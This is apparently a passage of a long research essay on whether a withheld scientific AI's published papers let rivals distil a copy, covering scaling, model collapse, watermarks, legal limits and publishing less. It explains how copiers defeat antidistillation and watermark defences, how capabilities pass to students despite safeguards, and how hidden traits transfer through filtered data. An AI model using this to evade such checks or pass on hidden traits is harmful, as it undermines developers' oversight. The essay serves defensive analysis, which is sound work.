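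None of these cases tests the third target, matching the teacher everywhere. SimpleFold's larger deficit on CASP14 suggests that a copy can do well on ordinary questions and fall behind on difficult ones, but all the questions were about protein structures. AlphaEarth, AlphaMissense and AlphaFold 2 do not propose theories, so even a perfect copy of one would not show whether the ability to propose them can be learned from published work.

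## What changes as the corpus grows, and what a copy learns about areas left out

BetaEarth and SimpleFold learned from tables that covered almost a whole field at once. A corpus of theories would grow paper by paper, and the laboratory might leave out some subjects permanently because it considers them dangerous. How much a copier gains from each new paper would then depend on the paper's subject.

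### More papers and more topics

Suppose a field has 100 topics and people ask equally many questions about each. Before it trains on the corpus, the student gives the same answer as the withheld model 40% of the time. After it trains on k papers about a topic, its agreement on that topic, in per cent, is

100 − 60 × 10/(10 + k)

In an invented example, training on ten papers about a topic raises the copy's agreement with the original AI on that topic from 40% to 70%, and training on 50 raises it to 90%. Disagreement in this example shrinks roughly as 1/k once the number of papers, k, is large, as in the simplest learning-theory bound. The distillation scaling law also has diminishing returns.

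The laboratory starts with ten papers on each of 20 topics. It can then write more about those 20 or move on to new ones. The table shows the student's average agreement over all 100 topics.

| Papers in total | All on the first 20 topics | Spread over as many topics as possible, with at least ten papers on each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 46% | 46% |
| 400 | 48% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 51.8% | 94.5% |

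With 200 extra papers on new topics, agreement reaches 52%. Extra papers on the old topics could never raise it above 52%, however many were added, because agreement on the other 80 topics would stay at 40%.

Real topics overlap, so a student trained on theories about carbon deposits on platinum will probably also improve a little on nickel. The true gap between the two columns would therefore be smaller.

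A larger corpus can also bring increasing returns. A copier who simulates every combination of three causes of catalyst failure gets 1,140 combinations from 20 published causes and 9,880 from 40, so doubling the published causes multiplies the possible training cases by almost nine. Some skills may also need a minimum number of examples. Yang and Bing's student hardly improved at composing hypotheses until it had seen more than about 1,000 examples, so students that learned nothing about a skill from 500 papers could start to learn it from 2,000.

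### Copying by accident

Developers can train on a published corpus without intending to, because the web crawls they use to train base models include papers. The crawls also include news reports, forum discussions and lecture notes that restate the same results.

In a well-documented case of accidental exposure, the training data for the base model of DeepSeek's R1 included answers from OpenAI's models. Referees for the journal Nature questioned DeepSeek about its methods. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the company told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model, like most others, would have taken in any AI-generated text already on the web.

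Such text could matter a great deal if it improves the base model's first guesses. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, reports that reinforcement learning alone raised an early version's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that this works when the right answer is already among the model's 15 or so most probable guesses, because training can then move it to the top. The article adds that the base model may have guessed well partly because of what DeepSeek collected from the web. Nobody has trained the same base model without the AI-written pages, so their contribution is unknown.

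AI-written text was already common online by then. The marketing software company Ahrefs examined 900,000 web pages new in April 2025 and detected some AI-written text on 74%, though only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-written. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated that about half of new online articles in early 2025 were mostly AI-written. The two firms measured different things, and both used automatic detectors, which make mistakes. Most of this text presumably came from ordinary chatbots, so the estimates show how easily AI text gets into training data but not how much a scientific corpus would add.

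A scientific corpus would be a tiny part of a web crawl. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the 5,000 papers imagined earlier, with 125 million tokens, would make up about one token in 118,000 of a dataset that size. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter applies when each fact appears about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, they found that a model stores roughly half as much. A theory explained on thousands of websites could appear that often, but a lemma in a single manuscript could not unless a developer deliberately repeated scientific papers in the training data.

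Accidental copying should therefore spread little beyond the withheld model's best-known results. It would still help deliberate copiers, because their next base model would already have learned those results.

### Whether AI text spoils the models that train on it

Some researchers expect AI-written training data to make later models worse, and this decline, called model collapse, would limit accidental copying. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each new generation on text written by the previous one. In one example, a passage about medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails by the ninth generation.

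Rare ideas disappear first. Suppose that 10% of texts about failing catalysts mention the poisoning theory, and that each new model trains on 20 such texts written by the previous one. The chance that none of the 20 mentions poisoning is 0.9²⁰, about 12%. Once that happens, no later model in the chain can learn the theory from its predecessor.

Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when each generation kept 10% of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that collapse depends on throwing old data away. In its simplest case, a model fits a linear rule to noisy data and then generates the data for the next model. If the new data replace the old, the error after ten generations is ten times the error after one. If developers add each new batch to everything that came before, the batch from generation i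 increases the error by only 1/i² as much as the first. The total after ten generations is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

times the original error, and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same contrast in small language models. The web resembles the second case, because new AI text joins older human text instead of replacing it.

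*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024) is less reassuring. It proves, for another simple kind of model, that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a larger training set from improving performance. Developers can avoid some of this by filtering out bad text, but this is harder when the bad text is fluent.

Model collapse gives a laboratory little protection against copying. Experiments on collapse follow models that learn from the errors of similar models. A withheld scientific model's papers would contain discoveries missing from human text, and a copier needs to train on them only once. Collapse is a bigger danger for a copier who repeatedly trains student models on other students' unchecked output. In mathematics, the copier can use Lean to remove invalid proofs at each round.

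### Harmless publications and dangerous abilities

If the laboratory publishes on 99 of the 100 topics and leaves out the most dangerous one, the student's average agreement looks almost the same as if it had published on all of them. Safety depends on how much the student learns about the missing topic from the other 99.

A general theory can cover cases that the laboratory never discussed. For example, a law for burning carbon also covers temperatures missing from the published tables. Leaving out predictions about a dangerous subject therefore gives only weak protection if a published theory already implies them.

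Harmless text can also teach general skills. OpenAI warns that training on many of its models' benign answers about coding and defensive security may teach a model skills that also apply to cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains that defensive and offensive work often draw on the same knowledge. For example, defenders and attackers both need to find flaws in programs. The accounts of OpenAI's comparison of reasoning traces with visible text don't show how large this effect is. Kaunismaa and colleagues (2026) found that training an open model on the answers a safeguarded model was willing to give can close part of the gap in hazardous ability between them.

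Better general skills can help a student complete a task that requires knowledge the corpus omits, but they help little if the student almost always fails the steps that need that knowledge. Suppose eight of a task's ten steps need general skills such as planning and checking for errors, and the other two need specialist knowledge that the corpus omits. If a student completes each general step with probability 0.7 and each specialist step with probability 0.5, it completes the whole task with probability 0.7⁸ × 0.5², or about 1.4%. If training on harmless papers raises the probability for each general step to 0.9, the chance of completing the task rises to about 10.8%, although the student has learned nothing about the specialist steps. But if it completes each specialist step only one time in 100, its chance of completing the task stays below one in 20,000 after the same training.

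The corpus is therefore most dangerous when the base model already knows the hazardous facts but lacks the skill to use them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the facts are missing, by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. The filtered models knew far less about those threats but did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with other safeguards did.

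This suggests that a model does not easily recover specialist knowledge from the harmless text around it. The 300 million tokens were about the missing subject itself and came to more than twice the text in 5,000 papers, so 5,000 harmless papers should restore even less. But the models were small, and the tests mostly measured knowledge. A much stronger student might work out some of what it had never read. The filtered models could also use hazardous information given in the prompt, so an owner who found the missing facts elsewhere could combine them with whatever skills the student had learned from the corpus.

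Few copiers would start from a filtered model. Most downloadable base models were trained on large parts of the web, including much of what *Deep Ignorance* removed. Leaving a subject out of the corpus therefore protects only what the withheld model has discovered about it.

The withheld model may also repeat some of its own training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave the open model OLMo 2 only the markers that open a user's message and let it continue. Many of the results were nearly the same as examples from its later training, often with only the numbers or the wording changed. Simple text matching missed at least nine in ten of them. Barbero and colleagues conclude that anyone who distils a model is partly training on its original data. If a scientist AI had learned from confidential experiments, its explanations might repeat some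 of the measurements. Readers couldn't prompt the model for more, so the laboratory would only have to check each explanation before publishing it. It could not rely on a search for exact matches to do this.

### Hidden traits and shared base models

A student can even learn a trait from text unrelated to that trait, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered these to remove any reference to the preference. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on the numbers and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

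An invented model with three weights, a, b and c, shows why a shared base model could matter. All three start at zero. The model writes the number a + b, and its preference for owls is a. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, so the teacher writes 1. The student starts from the same base model and trains only on that number. Standard training raises a and b equally until they add up to 1, so each becomes 0.5 and the student has half the teacher's preference for owls. Suppose another developer's model also writes a + b, but its preference for owls is c. Training that model on the same number leaves c at zero, so it gains no preference for owls.

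Later studies have found some transfer between different base models, though usually much less than between copies of the same one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared thousands of small students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students had a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase among those was 35.3 percentage points. When one came from the Pythia family and the other from OLMo, only 14% did, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

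Tang and colleagues also found one way a trait can pass from teacher to student. They kept only how often the teacher began its sequences with each number, then drew new numbers at random in those proportions. These artificial sequences produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. A student from any family can learn such frequencies, even if they affect it less.

Other groups disagree about whether the effect crosses between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher told to love cats. A Llama student then named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student did so in 57–80%. Each setting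 had only one training run, but smaller repeated runs showed the same gap.

The training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect vanishes when researchers train the whole network instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect after training the whole of a very small network.

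Papers may carry traits between base models more easily than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a trait passed between model families through ordinary language. It also cites a study by Shah and colleagues in which language carried traits to a different model more readily than numbers did. Language can carry more associations that any model can pick up, so some of this may be ordinary learning from hints that the filters missed. For example, a scientist AI that always described one kind of theory slightly more favorably could pass that bias to any reader, including a human.

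Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether abilities can spread in the same way. In every experiment, the teacher and student came from the same base model. One teacher had learned to count letters in lists of words. A student trained on 11,000 of that teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved its counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%. The teacher scored 95.2%. In a control run, a student trained on the base model's answers did not improve.

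The second ability was new to the student. The teacher had learned to imitate a small random neural network that turns four numbers into four others, which no model could have learned from the web. Dubiński and colleagues measured success by R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that a model explains. The teacher scored 0.92. A student trained only on the teacher's unrelated text learned to answer with four numbers, but scored 0.00. A student scored 0.38 when its training also included the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position.

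A published corpus gives readers only text, so this result is reassuring about wholly new abilities. The letter-counting result is less reassuring, because text alone strengthened an ability the student already had, and 11,000 answers is not unusually many. A copier could benefit from this only by starting from the same base model as the laboratory, so a company that trains its own base model and never releases it is fairly safe. But a smaller organisation might build its scientist AI on a model that anyone can download, and training a copy on its published papers could then strengthen abilities that the papers don't cover.

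### The time a corpus saves

Rivals would make progress even if the laboratory published nothing. In 2026, Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. The harm from a published corpus is therefore the time it saves a rival, which is roughly

time saved = time the rival would need alone − time the rival needs with the corpus

If collecting the papers and training a student takes longer than catching up without them, the rival has no reason to use the corpus. Suppose it takes two months. A rival that is four months behind saves two months, and one that is 24 months behind saves 22.

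The time the corpus saves a rival differs by ability, so each ability needs its own estimate. The corpus might save two years on a particular theory of catalyst failure but almost no time on learning to find theories, because finished papers contain little about how to do that. The four-month average comes from publicly available general models. A withheld model could be much further ahead, especially in a field where it has learned from experiments that nobody else can see.

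A published result saves a rival a lot of effort when it takes a lot of work to find but is easy to use. If a laboratory ran thousands of experiments to find a theory that fits on one page, a rival gets nearly all the benefit by reading that page. The saving is also large if few other groups are close to finding the result, or if it gives students a way to check their own answers in a field that had none.

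A withheld model's papers add almost nothing when other models can already do the same work. At least four systems have solved every problem on PutnamBench, so another model's solutions to those problems would help a developer very little. Guerra's team found that open-weight models were already comparable to the most advanced models in its biosecurity tests. If a withheld model were only as capable as those open-weight models, its harmless papers would hardly change what a malicious user could do.

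Copiers also have better teachers available. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed ones. A developer can query an open-weight teacher without limit, so a fixed corpus is worth using only where the withheld model has knowledge that the available teachers lack.

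But rivals' progress also depends partly on distillation, so the four-month lag might be longer without it. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for models they released in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. Anthropic claims that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time it would take to develop them independently. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, advises policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they impose new restrictions.

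Companies are also making it harder to collect answers from their models. The Indian Express reports Anthropic's claim that new measures have reduced the data harvested in distillation attacks by about 90% to 99%. If such defences last, rivals will fall further behind in the areas where they depended on query access. Published papers would then save them more time, even if the laboratory published no more than before.

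## Ways to make published work less useful for copying

A laboratory that publishes a withheld model's work can try to change the text so that it is less useful for training a copy, mark it so that copies can be traced, attach legal conditions, or publish less. Researchers have tested the first two mainly on chatbots answering customers' questions. Some defences that suit a chatbot would ruin a paper, because scientists have to follow and check the argument, while customers often need only a correct answer.

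### Text that teaches badly

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the best-known way to alter the text. A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, and this method shifts those probabilities away from tokens that would help a student model learn. The laboratory can't know which student a copier will use, so it measures how much the tokens would help a small model of its own, called the proxy student.

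Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, describe the method as an approximation to a simple rule. Let p(w) be the teacher's normal probability for a token w, and let v(w) measure how much training on w would improve the proxy on some test problems. The teacher then draws tokens with probabilities proportional to

p(w) × e^(−λv(w))

where λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose a teacher is about to name the deposit on a catalyst and gives "carbon" 0.6 and "coke", the engineers' word for it, 0.4. If v is 1 for "carbon" and −1 for "coke", and λ is 0.5, the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64. The sentence is still true, but the teacher now prefers the less instructive word.

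When the defence is strong enough to be useful, the damage is easier to see. One altered solution that Allouah and colleagues print begins "raideight people fit in a row on an airplane". According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), when the defence lowers the teacher's accuracy by about 20%, the student's accuracy falls by about 40%, to below that of a student with no distillation. Making the teacher's word choice more random hardly hurts the student, even when it lowers the teacher's accuracy by the same amount.

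Those results assume that the copier trains on every text equally. Allouah and colleagues also tested a copier who weights each text in proportion to e^(ηv). Here v is now the value of the whole text to the copier's own student, and η sets how selective the copier is. This weighting is the laboratory's rule with the sign reversed. The copier needs some test problems to estimate v, but no new answers from the teacher, so the method would work on a public archive.

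The table shows their results on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the student was Llama 3.2 3B.

| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, adapted weights | Teacher's writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.00× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93× |
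| GSM8K, product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.00× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.85× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.33× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered an unadapted student's score by 23 percentage points and an adapted student's by only about 5, roughly as much as it lowered the teacher's. Discarding garbled text would not have been enough to get this result. In a separate run, filters for repeated words and stray characters raised the unadapted student's score by 2.6 points, and using adapted weights without any filter gave a score almost 16 points higher still. Allouah and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on what a copier could recover, because they allowed no other adaptation.

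Further training can also undo the defence. Javaheri and colleagues altered a teacher model's text enough to lower the teacher's accuracy by 10% or 30%. Students trained on that text did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning they almost caught up with a student of the unaltered teacher, and they beat one trained with reinforcement learning alone. The harm lasted only when the alteration lowered the teacher's accuracy by 86%. The students had only 0.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large models.

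The product of experts in the table is Allouah and colleagues' own defence, which takes less compute. It multiplies the teacher's probability for each token, raised to the power 1 − γ, by the proxy's, raised to the power γ, and rescales. Its solutions are much easier to follow than those from antidistillation sampling, but it would be a strange choice for a scientific model. It suppresses whatever the teacher rates as likely and a weaker model doesn't, and in a scientific paper that includes the new findings worth publishing. Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.9 to a newly discovered cause and 0.1 to the textbook cause, while the proxy assigns them 0.01 and 0.99. With the γ of 0.65 used on GSM8K, the discovery's probability falls from 0.9 to about 0.1.

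### Rewriting and removing the reasoning

A laboratory can also let the teacher write normally and change the text afterwards. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second language model rewrite each solution. To find good instructions for the rewriter, they had a model propose some, trained proxy students on the rewritten solutions, and used the students' scores to guide the next proposals. On GSM8K, the teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriter corrected some mistakes. The accuracy of a Llama 3.2 3B student fell from 57.7% to 8.6%.

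This defence is less ideal than it looks, because in at least one dataset the rewriter mostly deleted the reasoning. Allouah and colleagues examined the GSM8K training data that Ma and colleagues had released and found that the median solution had shrunk from 240 words to 2. Nearly 72% of the rewrites had five words or fewer.

Ma and colleagues tested copiers who adapt. Paraphrasing the rewritten solutions before training made the students worse, and so did giving more weight to the most informative steps. But neither method can help much if a solution is only two words long. A better test would have used a copier who has another model reconstruct the missing reasoning.

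*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Jiang compared nine versions of simpler defences, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a Qwen2.5 student half its size, and only one made a large difference. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's solutions cut the student's score on MATH-500 from 67.8% to 31.4%, but didn't lower its programming score. With paraphrasing as free as possible, the student scored 69.4% on MATH-500, slightly higher than with no defence. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but barely affected its mathematics or programming. Jiang's copier didn't try to get round the defences, so a competent one should do at least as well. The results might differ if the teacher and student came from different model families.

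*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceGuard, a method intended to do less visible damage. It changes the few sentences in a model's reasoning that lay out the next step or express doubt about the last one, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". This disrupts the student's training without altering the calculations. TraceGuard would give a published paper little extra protection, because authors take such sentences out anyway.

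### Why a proof is hard to poison

If the laboratory changes a step in a proof so that it teaches something false, the proof becomes invalid, and a referee or Lean may find the error. If every step remains valid, a student that learns to write such steps learns valid mathematics. Altering theories and predictions creates a similar problem. Publishing a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.61 would mislead the student, but it would also mislead the engineer deciding whether to burn off a catalyst.

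The laboratory can still choose which proof to publish, because one theorem can have many valid proofs. It could publish one that checks thousands of cases by computer and withhold a short one built on a new idea. The published proof would establish the theorem but teach a student little about finding others. It would also disappoint mathematicians, who often read a proof for the idea. Javaheri and colleagues similarly argue that leaving out steps harms researchers as well as copiers.

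*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes this conflict for reasoning models in general, where unnatural text is harder to imitate but also less useful to legitimate users. A company can reduce this conflict in a chatbot by hiding the reasoning and showing only the answer, but people read a paper mostly for its reasoning.

### Defences that depend on queries

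Some defences control who gets which answer, without changing the text itself. In Diao and colleagues' lossless anti-distillation sampling, the provider sets the random numbers a model uses when it writes, based on the meaning of the question and the number of times that account has asked something similar. A person with one account still gets ordinary, varied answers, but a copier who spreads similar questions over 50 accounts gets related answers from all of them, so much of the extra data is redundant.

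Coordinating accounts does not protect a public archive, because the archive has no accounts. Everyone downloads the same file, and a copier needs it only once. The method is meant to stop copiers from getting more text by opening more accounts. They already can't do that with an archive, but they can still train on the published papers. Limits on the number of questions and monitoring for suspicious ones also fail, because the laboratory sees at most a download, and a copier can avoid even that by using a mirror site.

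### Watermarks that pass to a student

If the laboratory can't prevent copying, it may still want to prove that it happened. One method is to mark the text statistically. At each position, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine a "green list" of, say, half the vocabulary, and the teacher slightly favours tokens on that list. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

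A student that trains on such text picks up a weaker version of the same preference. To test a suspect model, the laboratory gives it n passages and measures g, the average probability that its next token is green. An innocent model should score about 0.5. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, prove that the chance of an innocent model scoring g or higher is at most

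e^(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

If g is 0.52, this limit is 0.45 with 1,000 passages, which is too high to prove anything, but 0.0003 with 10,000. So the laboratory can detect a faint mark if it can test the suspect model on enough passages. The test is more efficient when the model's weights are public, because the laboratory can read the probabilities directly instead of sampling one token per passage.

Xu and colleagues' own method favours green tokens to which a proxy student already gives high probability, since a student learns these most easily. It lowered the chance of a false alarm from 0.09 to 0.01 at equal teacher accuracy on GSM8K. At 0.01, a laboratory testing 100 models that were not trained on its work should still expect to wrongly flag about one of them.

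The mark also fades when the student trains on unmarked text. Xu and colleagues found this even with a strong mark that lowered the teacher's accuracy to 52%. The same teacher scored about 87% with no defence in Allouah and colleagues' tests. If a developer took in 5,000 papers as part of a web crawl, the student would probably show no trace of the mark. A developer who fine-tuned on the papers alone would be easier to catch.

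Ma and colleagues marked the teacher's solutions differently, by inserting an invented association, written as "trigger = target", into 10% of them. They then questioned the suspect model to see whether it had learned the association. The table compares this method with other watermarks on GSM8K, using 20 test questions. A false alarm is a positive result for a model trained without distillation.

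| Watermark | Detected, Llama 3.1 8B | Detected, Llama 3.2 3B | Detected, Qwen2.5 1.5B | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented association (Ma and colleagues) | 100% | 99% | 100% | 0–2% |
| Inserted message (an earlier method) | 100% | 52% | 100% | 0–2% |
| Green list | 0% | 0% | 88% | 0–1% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99–100% |

Synonym replacement flagged every copy, but only because it flagged almost every model, whether or not it was a copy. The green list did badly, perhaps because 20 questions are too few for a test that relies on averages. With only five questions, the invented association identified 98–100% of the Qwen and larger Llama students, but only 55% of the smaller Llama ones. It also survived paraphrasing and a filter that severely damaged the student's mathematics by deleting the tokens around every equals sign.

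That copier, however, did not know what to look for. Thousands of people would read a public archive, and they would soon notice a meaningless equation in every tenth paper. Once someone had posted the mark online, a copier could delete it and keep the rest. The mark would also be a deliberate false statement in a scientific record.

A green list is more acceptable because it affects only the choice between words that would both fit. Ordinary prose offers many such choices, but formulas offer few. Editors may also change some of the marked words before publication. A copier could have another model restate every paper before training on it, which would remove much of the pattern but keep the theorems.

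### Detecting a copy without a watermark

In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for signs of copying in unmarked text. They compare the suspect model with an earlier version of itself to see which possible teacher's text it has improved most at predicting. For example, if its average prediction error has fallen from 2.0 to 1.5 on teacher A's text and from 1.9 to 1.7 on teacher B's, the larger improvement points to A, even though B's text was easier to predict at the start.

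With four candidates, this method identified the right teacher for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues had trained. It also picked R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly released models known to have learned from it. In one test, the signal appeared after only 32 training examples.

Deciding whether any of the candidates is the teacher is harder. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold for how far the leading candidate must be ahead of the next. They detected 13 of their 19 students, with no false alarms when they removed the true teacher from the list. But when they set the threshold without using any students of the teacher in question, 5 of the 19 tests gave a false alarm. They detected six of the seven released models, with no false alarms. A laboratory could reduce false alarms for its own withheld model by training some students on the model's papers and using them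 to set the threshold.

Papers may not leave a strong enough signal, though. Rawat and colleagues could not identify R1 as the teacher of any of its students when they tested with only R1's final answers and not its reasoning traces. Those students had trained on the traces, so the result doesn't directly cover a student that trained on papers. Llama 3.3 70B is a closer case because it doesn't write long reasoning. When it was among the candidate teachers, the method correctly identified it for all seven of its students, but the signal was so faint that only one student passed the test for detection.

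The method also needs the suspect model's token probabilities and an earlier version of that model for comparison. A company that had copied a model would have little reason to supply either. If the corpus was already on the web when the earlier version was trained, both versions' training data may include it, leaving no difference to measure.

### After a copy has been found

A positive test shows that a model probably learned from certain text. It can't show whether the developer meant to copy the withheld model or merely collected the papers in a web crawl. A laboratory with other evidence could use the result in court, or to persuade customers and governments not to buy the copy.

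Legal action works best against a company with assets and customers in a country whose courts will hear the case. If the company operates elsewhere, the laboratory may have to rely on its own government to impose sanctions or restrict chip sales, which could slow the next copy but would not shut down the existing one. If the copier releases the model's weights, detection becomes easier because the laboratory can measure every probability, but it also becomes much less useful because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them.

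Detection could still help a laboratory decide what to publish next. Without cooperation from anyone suspected of copying, the laboratory could train its own student models on parts of the corpus and test them to find out which kinds of papers pass on the most ability.

### Licences and copyright

Several developers restrict training on their models' output in their terms of use. The terms of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold Server, a website where researchers can run AlphaFold 3 without having its weights, bar users from training similar structure predictors on its output. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using output to develop competing models. Jiang notes that such rules are hard to enforce by technical means, because a question asked to collect training data looks like any other question.

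OpenAI took the opposite approach with its mathematics manuscripts, whose open-source licence probably allows anyone to train on them. A customer who paid for a proof from one of its commercial models could therefore face a restriction on training that doesn't apply to readers of the free manuscripts.

A contract restricting the use of a laboratory's papers binds only the people who agree to it. Suppose a researcher promises not to train on a paper or share it, then posts it online, where a stranger downloads it. The laboratory can sue the researcher for breaking the promise, but the stranger promised nothing. A notice at the foot of a web page doesn't solve this, because courts generally want evidence that the reader knew of the terms and accepted them.

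Authors usually rely on copyright in such cases because it applies to strangers too. Copyright claims on AI-written papers are weak. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing prompts is not enough to make someone the author of what a model generates. In March 2025, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work needs a human author. People who edit or arrange a manuscript can have rights in what they added. But copyright protects only the wording, so a copier could restate every theory in new words and train on the restatements.

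Legislation could apply to people who have not signed any agreement. Hartman and colleagues report that recent US legislative proposals explicitly target the extraction of capabilities from closed models. The campaigns that have alarmed the US government used fraudulent accounts to query commercial models. A law against such conduct would not cover a copier who downloaded papers from a public site. A law broad enough to cover that copier would be hard to write without also covering developers whose web crawls happened to include the papers, and universities that train models on scientific literature.

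### Publishing less

The most reliable defence is to leave out what a copier needs, and for some predictions readers may lose little by it. In an earlier example, a copier used two published probabilities, 0.88 and 0.73, to work out the teacher's 0.27 for a third catalyst. If the laboratory rounds them to 0.9 and 0.7, the same calculation gives 0.14. The rounding would hardly matter to an engineer, but the errors differ from case to case, so a copier with hundreds of rounded predictions could average most of them out.

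Publishing results without explanations withholds more. A laboratory could announce a theorem and let an independent group check the unpublished proof in Lean. Mathematicians would know that the theorem was true and could build on it, but they would learn no new method. Rivals might still find their own proofs, as they did for PutnamBench. Lean can't check a theory of catalyst failure, so outsiders would have to trust the laboratory or repeat the experiments. Unexplained results would also rule out the step-by-step questioning that Bengio and colleagues wanted.

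Delaying publication reduces the time that a corpus saves a rival. For the rival in the earlier example that was 24 months behind, publishing a year late would cut the saving from 22 months to 10. For the rival four months behind, a two-month delay would eliminate the saving. Delay also makes every other scientist wait, and even two months could be too long for a medical discovery.

The laboratory could instead show the full work only to vetted readers, as OpenAI has done by leaving its Yang–Mills proof with a committee of physicists. It can have each reader sign a contract, and it can put a different watermark in each copy so that it can trace a leak. But the risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking the work in a given year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak that year is 18% with 20 readers and 87% with 200. Having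 fewer readers lowers the risk, but a group small enough to keep the work secret may be unable to check thousands of pages.

In September 2026, an advisory group of mathematicians recommended that developers disclose the prompts, the computing used and the process behind a result. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a system is good at mathematics or made thousands of attempts, of which only the lucky ones were published. The group also objects to tests on models that are closed to researchers.

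Of these requests, a full record of the process would help a copier most, because it could include the abandoned approaches and changes of plan that finished papers leave out. Prompts would help only a little, since a copier can already use a theorem's statement as the question. The amount of computing and the number of failures would help least, because they are single figures, useful for judging a result but almost worthless as training data. A laboratory worried about copying could release these two figures for every result and let a few independent mathematicians inspect the full records on its premises.

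The laboratory could not answer the objection to closed models by publishing more text, because researchers want to set their own problems and see what the model does. It could let some researchers do this under supervision. That would give them query access, so defences such as Diao and colleagues' would be useful again.
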